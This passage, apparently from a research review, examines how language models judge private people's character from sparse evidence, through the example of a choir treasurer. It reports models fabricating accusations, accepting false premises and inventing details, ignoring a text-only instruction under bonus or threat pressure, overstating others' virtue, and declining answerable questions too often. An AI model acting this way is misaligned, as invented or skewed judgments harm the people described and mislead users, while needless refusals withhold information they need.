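Less text made the ratings worse. With about 1,000 tokens of interview, GPT-4o mini's best correlation was 0.22, but with 100 tokens most correlations were below 0.06. The treasurer's notices are probably shorter than 100 tokens, and they contain nothing she said herself.

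A model that settles on one trait may then add others. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared how 385 traits relate to one another inside a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and in millions of people's ratings of fictional characters. The two patterns correlated at 0.77. So once a model has called the treasurer "careful", it might add the traits people usually associate with careful characters. This would explain how one weak inference leads to a full description of someone's character, but Geng and colleagues didn't test whether models add traits this way.

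### Kind guesses about motives

Models may also judge people too kindly. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) described a student named Lucia who lets a classmate look something up on her iPad. The story contains almost no evidence about Lucia's character, yet five models rated her trustworthiness and moral character between 6.1 and 8.2 out of 9 on average. When the classmate broke the iPad, her scores rose to between 7.4 and 8.8, although having something broken doesn't make a person more moral. People show the same bias, but it was larger in most of the models.

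The experiment was small, with about ten answers per model for each version of the story. Liu asked for a number and discarded replies that didn't give one, whereas Wang and Song let models choose "cannot determine". Liu's scores therefore don't show how often a model would decline to judge Lucia if given that option.

Larger studies have examined motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with 867 people who had read nearly the same story. In the story, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is overbilling an insurer, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The story gives no reason for Bauer's choice.

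The models mostly agreed with people about which choices reflected better character, but they attributed kinder motives to Bauer. On a six-point scale, they rated the wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.91 points lower, and the wish to harm or humiliate someone 1.07 points lower. People rated the wish to help about the same whether Bauer reported the fraud or kept quiet, but the models' ratings were 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when Bauer reported it. Both groups inferred motives the story doesn't state, and Bauer has no real motives to check them against, so the people may have been too suspicious.

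A model might give low ratings for hostility because it has learned not to express suspicion. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this in Gemma 4 12B by training simple detectors to recognize motives in its internal activity. They found little sign that the model internally attributed a hostile motive to the person, so it didn't seem to be leaving one out of its ratings. But its ratings of good motives were much higher than the internal signal. When Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic, the signal for concern for others was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79, on scales where 0 matches texts that state self-interest and 1 matches texts that state concern for others. The model therefore seemed to add virtue when it answered. The detectors may have missed other signs of motive, and Wu and Shi could apply them to only one fairly small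 model. Four newer Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings, but researchers outside Anthropic can't examine their internal activity.

Wu and Shi also asked Gemma to complete a sentence about why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. Gemma named a hostile motive in 0–1% of its answers, compared with 8.5–16.3% of people's answers. When they added one sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to 55–93%. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair instead raised it to 7% at most.

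If a user mentions that the treasurer fell out with the conductor last year, a model that would otherwise have described her generously might explain her next decision as spite. A grudge is relevant evidence, so some change in the description is reasonable, but people with grudges also report wrongdoing because it is wrong.

It isn't clear how far this generosity extends. When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on duty and concern for others. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models were more lenient than people when judging how far patients were at fault. The models' average rating was 2.90 on a seven-point scale, while people's was 4.84. Neither result offers much reassurance to someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because ChatGPT invented both the crime and the judgment in his case.

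### Everyday disputes

Models do use evidence about blame when a story includes it. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders a strike on a building that looks empty. Two subordinates know that workers are inside, but the general does not. The models partly agreed with human experts, and larger models agreed more.

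In ordinary conversation, the evidence usually comes from one side. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, tested four models on 690 simulated questions in which people asked whether they had been wrong in a quarrel with a relative, coworker or someone else. None of the models declined to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often discussed the quarrel without giving one. A model classified these replies, and its labels matched human labels 87% of the time.

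The replies also included claims about the absent person's feelings and intentions, such as "They didn't mean to hurt you". The user may find this comforting, but the model's only evidence is the user's description. A choir member who describes an argument with the treasurer over the accounts and asks "Was I wrong?" could therefore also receive an unrequested judgment of the treasurer.

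## How incentives and loaded questions fill gaps in the evidence

Sun and colleagues suggest that asking a model for a letter of recommendation practically forces it to make things up, because a letter that claimed nothing would be useless. Rewards for definite answers and questions that assume part of their own answer can also pressure a model to answer. Researchers have tested both of these pressures, mostly on facts about well-known people.

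### Famous names in silent texts

Wang and Song showed in an experiment with celebrities' names that a label can be true but unsupported. To separate what a text contains from what a model remembers, they took the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people and removed five that weren't about one real individual, such as those on a dynasty and a legal doctrine. They then wrote short texts, each about an ordinary person who shared a name with someone in the remaining 995.

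Some texts contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, or by mentioning only a birth year and a job fixing leaking pipes. Other texts did not mention occupation, age, country or gender, and the correct label for these was "cannot determine".

Each text also appeared with up to four control names. The names in the table are made-up illustrations, apart from Sheryl Crow's.

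| Name in the text | Illustration | Purpose | Silent texts where GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The celebrity's own | Sheryl Crow | Tests whether the model uses its memory | 17.0% |
| One small change | Sheryl Crew | Tests whether a near match is enough | About 1% |
| Same first name | Sheryl Hart | Tests the effect of the first name alone | 0% |
| Same surname | Diane Crow | Tests the effect of the surname alone | 0% |
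| Synthetic, matched on region and gender | Diane Hart | Shows what the model does without a celebrity to remember | 0% |

When a text contradicted the facts of a celebrity's life, none of the three models gave the label that fit the real facts instead. When the text left out the celebrity's age, country and occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes supplied them. One text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "entertainment" as her occupation, with the explanation that she "is identified as an entertainer". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" every time these details were missing.

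The effect was strongest for people who drew attention throughout the year (30.7 points for occupation) and weakest for those who drew it in a single month (7.3 points). The number of page views made no clear difference, but everyone in the sample was famous.

Nearly all the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied from memory were true of the celebrity, so it was borrowing them rather than inventing them. With synthetic names, its labels never matched the celebrity's. If it had often guessed among the 16 occupations, some guesses would have matched by chance, so it probably made up few or no labels.

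That is fairly good news for the choir's treasurer, unless she has the same name as someone the model has learned about. But a user who asks a chatbot about her is unlikely to tell it to rely only on the evidence or to offer "cannot determine" as an answer.

### Threats and rewards

Wang and Song then added a single sentence to the instructions. In one version, they warned that labels would be checked against experts' labels and that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project. In another, they promised a bonus for every definite label. In a third, they told the model to work as fast as it could.

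The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about silent texts. The figures for occupation, age and country are percentage-point gaps between famous and synthetic names. The last column covers all names, including those of people who aren't famous.

| Added sentence | Occupation | Age | Country | Declined to guess gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 | 67.7% |
| Work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 57.7% |
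| Threat | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 49.8% |
| Bonus | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 51.2% |

The threat added 8.7 points for occupation, and the bonus added 12.4. Wang and Song had committed to their predictions after studying 300 of the celebrities, and both effects appeared again in the other 695.

The effect of the bonus is unsurprising, since it rewarded the model for ignoring the instruction to use only the text. The threat is more worrying, because a company might add such a sentence hoping to get more careful work. Wang and Song argue that the model treats accuracy as agreement with the world. By that standard, answering from memory works well, since the model's memory of celebrities is nearly always right. Even with the bonus, 97.5% of the 672 labels that the text didn't support were true of the celebrity, so the pressure mostly led the model to take more labels from memory.

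The guesses about gender are more relevant to the treasurer. A first name hints at gender even when the model has learned nothing else about the person, and the model used that hint more often under pressure. It might use a stereotype about treasurers in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a first name is usually a good guide to gender, but being a treasurer is a poor guide to honesty.

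The bonus for definite answers didn't affect the other two models in the same way. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to guess gender more often (92.9%, up from 86.3%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly less often (91.8%, down from 93.4%). Neither began supplying remembered occupations, ages or countries to any meaningful extent.

### Ratings of job applicants

Wang and Song also asked for something closer to a character judgment. They gave the models notes about job applicants and asked them to rate each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, based only on the note. Some notes gave the applicant's age, job, home and income. Others mentioned only hobbies and pets, such as baking bread or a rescue dog called Biscuit.

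A famous name raised the average rating on the sparse notes by 0.28 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no effect. In the 695 celebrities kept back for testing, Gemini's result held up, but GPT's shrank to 0.15 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.14), so GPT's result is only suggestive.

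Gemini had never given a person's occupation from memory, yet its evaluations still changed with the name. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it makes up facts about people and still let irrelevant associations affect how it judges them.

Fame affected the ratings much less than the choice of model did. For applicants with ordinary names and sparse notes, Gemini gave an average rating of 1.08, GPT gave 4.70 and Claude gave 5.00. The models had to give a number, and they handled the missing evidence differently. Gemini's low score may mean only that nothing in the note qualifies the applicant, but a recruiter might conclude from it that she would be a bad leader.

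An irrelevant sentence could also change the rating. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met the celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was sparse and lowered it by 0.25 points when the note was detailed.

### Reminders and masked names

Wang and Song tried two simple remedies. They either reminded the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but wasn't that figure, or replaced the name with "[PERSON]". Each remedy reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's borrowing of occupations, ages and countries to zero and stopped it from giving applicants a celebrity's occupation. Replacing the name must also remove a famous name's effect on the leadership ratings, because the model no longer sees it. Wang and Song don't report whether the reminder does.

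The reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender. On texts that indicated the person's gender, its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Masking names raised accuracy on the same texts to 100% in all three models, apparently because they could no longer guess from the name and had to use the pronouns. But masking requires software that finds names reliably. It also removes information that some research needs, such as what a name suggests about someone's background, and it is useless if the task is to identify someone.

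A company can also run every text twice, with and without the name, and use the answer from the version without the name if the two disagree. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%, but it doubles the number of requests. The company can also use the share of disagreements to see how much names are affecting its results.

A letting agency could mask the treasurer's name in her two notices before asking a model to assess her, to stop the model from using anything it associates with her name. Masking wouldn't help if a web search had already added the page about her namesake's fine, because both women would then appear as "[PERSON]". A reminder about well-known public figures might not help either, since the namesake isn't one.

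### Questions that assume a falsehood

A loaded question pressures a model to accept its premise, even without offering a reward. A model can't directly answer "Why did the choir dismiss its treasurer?" without accepting that the choir dismissed her.

Two German experiments measured how often models accept false premises in questions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked 1,104 questions that falsely placed a party leader at a rival party's conference. One was whether the audience had failed to applaud after the center-left politician Lars Klingbeil gave a speech to the center-right CDU. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked 882 questions that misstated parties' policies rather than individuals' actions. One was whether voters had discovered that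 the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, which it does not want to do.

In both experiments, the same three models answered every question three times. Annotators judged whether each reply corrected the false claim, accepted it, or was unclear.

| Model | Leaders' actions: corrected | Leaders' actions: accepted | Parties' policies: corrected | Parties' policies: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
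| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 38% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 50% | 21% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 92% | 10% | 64% |

GPT-4o accepted plausible falsehoods more often than implausible ones. It accepted 18% of the claims about typical conference activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also accepted more claims when the two parties were politically close. This is bad for the treasurer, because choirs do sometimes dismiss treasurers, so the question would not seem odd.

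A model that accepts a false claim can also invent further details. Sieker and colleagues asked Llama a question that falsely assumed Tino Chrupalla, leader of the far-right AfD, had held a language course at the CDU's conference. Asked whether the AfD resented this, Llama said it did and invented the detail that some AfD members had criticized the course as cooperation with a party they reject.

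Lachenmaier and colleagues also checked what the models knew by asking direct questions, such as "Is it true that the AfD is in favor of permanent border controls?" GPT-4o answered 76.5% of these correctly, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why it corrected only 38% of the loaded questions. Even when it answered all six direct questions about a policy correctly, it corrected the loaded version in all three attempts only 53% of the time. When it got just two or three of the six right, which suggests it was guessing, it accepted the false claim in all three attempts 41% of the time.

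One proposed explanation for why models go along with loaded questions is that they imitate people's reluctance to contradict one another. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. A general habit of saying yes would produce the same gap, even if it didn't come from imitating politeness.

Some of the apparent knowledge may also have been guesswork, because the models came out in April and May 2024, before the June election the policies were for. All three models are now old, and two were small even when they came out.

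Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern with invented terms. Models did worse when asked what a term meant than when asked whether it existed, and worse still on questions such as why it got its name. Like "Why was she dismissed?", that last question asks for the reason behind something that never happened.

### "Is she honest?" and "Why was she dismissed?"

A user could ask a chatbot about the treasurer in several ways, with only her two notices as evidence.

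| Question | What it assumes about her | An unsupported answer | A supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is she honest?" | Nothing beyond her existence | "Yes, the members trust her." | "The notices don't settle that." |
| "Was she dismissed?" | That she had a post | "No, she is still treasurer." | "The notices report her election but no dismissal." |
| "Why was she dismissed?" | That the choir dismissed her | "Money was missing from the accounts." | "The notices don't mention a dismissal." |

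A model asked "Is she honest?" about a little-known treasurer can answer yes, no, or that it doesn't know, and if it guesses from stereotypes, it would probably say yes. "Why was she dismissed?" assumes a dismissal, which makes a favorable guess much harder. If the model accepts that assumption, it has to give a cause, and missing money is a familiar reason for dismissing a treasurer. The model would then accuse her of an invented crime, even though the user didn't mention crime or ask about her character.

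A chatbot can also go too far in correcting the question. The notices don't support the claim that the treasurer "was never dismissed", since the choir could have dismissed her after they were published. Sieker and colleagues could count a flat denial as correct because they knew the claims in their test were false. A chatbot asked about the treasurer lacks that information, so it can properly report only that it found no sign of a dismissal.

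### The cost of checking every question

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that having a model look for false presuppositions before it answers, an obvious remedy for loaded questions, considerably worsens its answers to ordinary ones. They compared several methods on four collections of questions, some with false presuppositions and some without. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, also scored the answers from 1 to 5. An answer got a 5 if it fully corrected the false claim in a loaded question or raised no needless doubts about an ordinary one.

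The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash got a 5 on questions about cancer, without any documents to consult.

| Method | Loaded questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| First decide whether the question contains a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |

Checking made the model challenge nearly everything. That is a bad bargain if most questions are sound. When Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had really asked chatbots, only about 13% contained a false presupposition. They therefore gave loaded questions a weight of 13% in an overall score:

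overall score = 0.13 × average for loaded questions + 0.87 × average for ordinary questions

For the cancer questions, this score is about 4.6 for direct answers and 1.7 for checking first. Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best. But the tuned prompt also scores about 4.6 and corrects many more false claims, so the trade-off may be less severe than their conclusion suggests.

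One paper attributes the harm to weak fact-checking. Given a list of presuppositions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. This may be partly because the instructions required it to answer only "true" or "false". It couldn't answer that it was unsure, so it may have rejected claims it merely couldn't confirm.

That matters a lot for private people, because a model can confirm almost no claims about them. If the choir had dismissed the treasurer, this kind of checker would probably deny it. The scoring also undervalues the best reply in her case, "I can't find any report that she was dismissed." That reply would get about a 3 whether or not she was dismissed, because the scale treats doubt as a partial failure. This is reasonable for medical questions, where a better-informed model could give a definite answer, but there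 may be nothing more to know about the treasurer.

### Pressure is not importance

The rumor formula multiplies ambiguity by importance. These experiments don't test it, because they vary the pressure to answer rather than importance. Wang and Song's bonus rewarded any definite label, whatever it was about, and nothing in the instructions made a stranger's occupation matter more to anyone. Their threat comes a little closer to varying importance, since the annotator could lose a place in the project, but it didn't make the person in the text matter more.

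Loaded questions also seem to provide evidence. Someone who asks why the choir dismissed the treasurer appears to know that it did. People usually accept such assumptions. If a friend mentions taking her dog to the vet, they don't ask her to prove that she has a dog. A model that accepts that the treasurer was dismissed may therefore be treating the user as a source rather than yielding to pressure. This is still dangerous if the user is only repeating a rumor, because the model's answer would look like independent confirmation.

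Wang and Song's experiment varies evidence and pressure together for factual labels. When the text contradicted the model's memory, remembered labels stayed at or below 0.1% whichever sentence Wang and Song added. When the text was silent, the bonus raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of remembered labels by 12.4 points. Pressure therefore had an effect only where evidence was missing, as a formula that multiplies the two would predict. This is only modest support for the formula, because a contradicting text gave the model an obvious right answer and left little room for pressure to change it. The model also had plenty of information about the celebrities, so a silent text is different from having learned nothing about someone.

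None of these studies varies both the amount of evidence and the pressure on the model for judgments of character. Wang and Song collected leadership ratings based on both sparse and detailed notes, but without the threat or the bonus. Sun and colleagues changed the task but always gave the model three facts. Researchers could use the applicant notes to test both together by adding the bonus to sparse and detailed notes, asking whether each applicant is honest, and letting the model answer "cannot determine". To also test the effect of the judgment's importance, they could tell the model in half of the cases that someone is about to trust the applicant with their savings.

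## When a model should decline to judge a person

If a model isn't offered an option like Wang and Song's "cannot determine", it needs its own rule for when to decline to judge someone such as the choir's treasurer. Always declining would protect her but make the model useless to people asking about someone whose conduct is well documented. Most research on when to decline uses factual questions, because researchers can mark the answers right or wrong.

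### PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI gave results for three models in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on how it tested those two models.

| Model | Right (accuracy) | Wrong (hallucination rate) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

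The last column is what is left after subtracting the other two, and presumably consists mostly of questions the model declined.

The newer o3 got more questions right than o1, but it also got twice as many wrong. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. The figures fit that explanation, since o3 attempted about 92 of every 100 questions and o1 about 63. With those 29 extra attempts, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI had expected the smaller o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world, but it wrote that the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

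Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test, so outsiders can't tell how obscure the people in it are. But the facts are probably easy to find online, since o3 with web browsing got 96.6% of the questions right and 2.4% wrong, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

OpenAI later measured hallucination differently for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), using conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But this test includes only errors that users noticed, so it would probably miss most invented traits.

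OpenAI also gave a hallucination rate from an internal test when it announced Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this rate was 4.2% in the first version of the announcement, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The company said such results vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

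### A test that penalizes wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test that rewards models for declining questions they would otherwise get wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a wrong answer lowers the score but declining does not.

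The test also has a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Suppose a model gets 95 questions right and 4 wrong, and declines one. Its hallucination rate is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, although only 4% of its replies are false.

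PersonQA's rate is a share of all the questions, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Under Artificial Analysis's formula, the PersonQA rates would have been about 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini. o3 would then look worse than o4-mini, even though o4-mini gave many more wrong answers.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and launched the revised test as version 1.1. Most models' scores fell as a result. The table compares two leading models on this version. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

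| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial or declined | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but it seldom declined to answer. When it didn't get a question right, it had usually given a wrong answer. Carbon was more cautious and usually declined the questions it didn't get right, and it had the highest net score.

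However, models can become more cautious without losing accuracy. On the version of the test before 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The contrast also isn't a fixed difference between companies. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates. A year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on accuracy instead.

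A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate listed on Artificial Analysis' page for the older version of *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined to answer almost every question.

### How confident a model should be

The right amount of caution depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

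p − k(1 − p)

This is greater than 0 when p(1 + k) is greater than k. The model should therefore answer only if

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

The table applies this rule to a model that is 60% confident.

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Confidence needed | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | Above 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Decline |

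Many tests count only right answers, which sets k at 0 and makes any guess worthwhile. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 60 correctly but can only guess at the rest. If it declines the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70, but it also gives about 30 false answers. With k at 1, it would score about 40 by guessing and 60 by declining.

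The choice of k can also change which model scores best. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Fable beats Carbon by 68 to 59 if there is no penalty for wrong answers. With a 1-point penalty, as in the net score, Fable loses by 46 to 54. With a 3-point penalty, Fable scores about 2 and Carbon about 45. Similarly, on PersonQA, o3 beats o1 only if the penalty is less than about 0.7 points.

### When a wrong answer harms someone else

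For a judgment of character, k can be the harm a false judgment does to the person judged, divided by the benefit of a true one. If a false accusation against the treasurer does 19 times as much harm as a true warning does good, then k is 19, and a model should accuse her only if it is more than 95% confident.

Developers have a reason to set k themselves rather than leave it to users. A user deciding whether to lend the treasurer money benefits from a true warning, but most of the harm from a false one falls on the treasurer, so a self-interested user would set k too low. Wrongly calling the treasurer honest can also do harm, because a lender who believes it may lose money.

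The threshold rule also has a serious flaw, because a model's confidence can come from a stereotype. If 80% of choir treasurers are honest, a model might be 80% confident that this one is. That confidence is high enough to answer when k is 3, even though neither notice bears on her honesty. If she belonged to a group that people distrust, the same reasoning could justify an accusation. A higher k would make this rarer but wouldn't rule it out.

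A model can report an average without turning it into a verdict on one person. Statistics might support the claim that most volunteer treasurers are honest, but calling a particular treasurer honest is a claim about her. For claims about an individual, a better rule would require the model to meet the threshold and also have evidence about that person. One could object that lenders use averages all the time and that ignoring them is irrational, but this rule would still let the model report them.

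A reply to "Is she honest?" that meets both conditions might read:

"I found a report in the parish newsletter that the members elected her treasurer, and another notice thanking her for running the raffle at the summer concert. I found nothing that bears on her honesty, so I can't judge it. If you're thinking of lending her money, people who have worked with her could tell you more, and a written agreement would protect you both."

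The two recorded facts pass any reasonable threshold, so the reply includes them and leaves out only the verdict. Its wording matters too. "I can't confirm that she is honest" is just as accurate, but a reader might take it as a hint that she isn't. "I can't discuss the allegations against her" would be worse, because it implies that there are allegations.

### Whether models follow such a rule

Models seem to use something like confidence when they decline to answer. The best evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They first made the models pick an answer and measured how much probability each model gave to its choice.

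They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not answering. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than other factors did, such as the question's difficulty or topic. To test whether confidence causes abstention, they changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it.

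Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so the most likely option must have had a probability of at least 25%, and a model that followed the instruction should have answered every question.

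These models are no longer new. The researchers also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so their results describe models that already abstained more often.

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and they propose stating the scoring rule in the question. For example, a question might state a threshold of 75%, which is equivalent to setting k at 3 (Moon, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, 2026). When Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

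Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions and found that the wording of the instruction affected abstention far more than the confidence threshold did. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

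The models almost completely ignored the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A poor estimate of their own accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain the failure. The larger models in the other two studies responded more to thresholds, so the failure may be partly due to these models' smaller size.

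If a company tells its chatbot to judge people only when it is 95% sure, Moon's result suggests that the chatbot may start declining more often just because the instruction mentions declining. To find out whether the chatbot is following the threshold, the company would have to check that it still answers when the evidence about someone is good.

### Training models to decline

Developers could instead train a model to decline, or have a second program decide whether to show the model's answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model.

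The first method rewarded the model for right answers and penalized it for wrong ones, with larger penalties at higher thresholds. The variations tested didn't produce consistent gains. The second method left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong. The selector estimates the probability that an answer is right and shows the answer only if that probability is above the threshold.

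The selector was compared with a simpler filter based on the original model's own assessment of its answers. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the combined results for the 65% and 85% thresholds were as follows.

| | Simple filter | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Answers that were wrong | 23.0% | 14.5% |

Out of every 100 questions, the selector answered about 26 correctly and the filter about 16, and each gave between 4 and 5 wrong answers. On a second collection, NQ-Open, the selector still did better than the filter but worse than declining every question. Moon had a similar problem with a threshold applied outside the model. The threshold beat the "I abstain" instruction at 75% on familiar questions, though not clearly, and did worse than it on a different collection.

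That is discouraging for the treasurer. Both collections consist of factual questions with known answers, and they differ from each other much less than trivia differs from the character of private people. Terven and colleagues also needed thousands of marked answers to train the selector, and nobody has an answer key for whether little-known people are honest.

Conformal abstention, as Terven and colleagues describe it, mathematically guarantees a limit on the probability that a model will give a wrong answer to a new question. A developer collects questions with known answers, scores the model's confidence on each, and sets the confidence cutoff for answering so that wrong answers are rare.

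This limit is weaker than it sounds, because declined questions count toward the total. Suppose the limit is 5% and the system answers only 10 questions out of 100. It could get 5 of those 10 wrong and still stay within the limit. A user who receives an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and here the chance would be 50%.

The guarantee also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the ones used to set the cutoff, which roughly means that both come from the same mixture. If the developer set the cutoff using questions about celebrities, the guarantee does not cover questions about choir treasurers. Because the guarantee is an average over all questions, errors could also be concentrated among the people with the least written about them.

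### Declining too often

Refusing to judge a person can do harm, which the threshold rule leaves out because it scores every refusal 0. Suppose the treasurer's last choir sued her for theft and won. Members about to elect her need to know that, and a model that refuses to discuss anyone's honesty wouldn't tell them. Refusals can also hurt the person being discussed. If an inquiry had cleared the treasurer of theft, a model that declined to discuss it would leave a false rumor uncorrected.

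The rule can take this into account. If declining costs c points, the model should answer when

p > (k − c) ÷ (1 + k)

With k at 3 and c at 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. But c varies from person to person. It is high when the model has good evidence to report, as in the court case. It is close to zero for the real treasurer, because a model with only two notices has no information about her honesty to withhold. So a model should decide from the evidence it has rather than refuse a whole category of questions.

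Models sometimes decline to answer even when they have enough evidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a version that can browse and carry out tasks, on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Only some of the questions give enough information to choose an answer. OpenAI reported that the agent did worse than o3 on these, largely because it mistakenly declined to answer.

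Moon's 91% is a more extreme example, since all of those questions had answers. When forced to answer, the models got 35% to 61% of them right, so they must have declined many they could have answered correctly. Interventions on models' internal circuits have also tended to reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

The trade-off may be smaller in the newest models. According to OpenAI, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for questions about other people's character, so it isn't clear whether Astra's answers to those improved too.

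### Confidence in a judgment that nobody can mark

The threshold rule depends on p, the probability that an answer is right. This probability has a clear meaning for a birthday, and anyone with the birth certificates could check whether a model is well calibrated. For "She is honest", people first have to agree on what would make the answer right.

Suppose a model is 70% confident that each of 100 treasurers is honest. Auditors find nothing wrong in 95 sets of accounts, while a survey finds that most choir members consider 60 of the treasurers honest. The model's confidence was too low if the audits are the standard and too high if the survey is. Neither standard is obviously correct, since a dishonest treasurer can keep good accounts or be popular enough to mislead the choir. A judgment that someone is "evasive" is even harder to check, because there is no equivalent of an audit.

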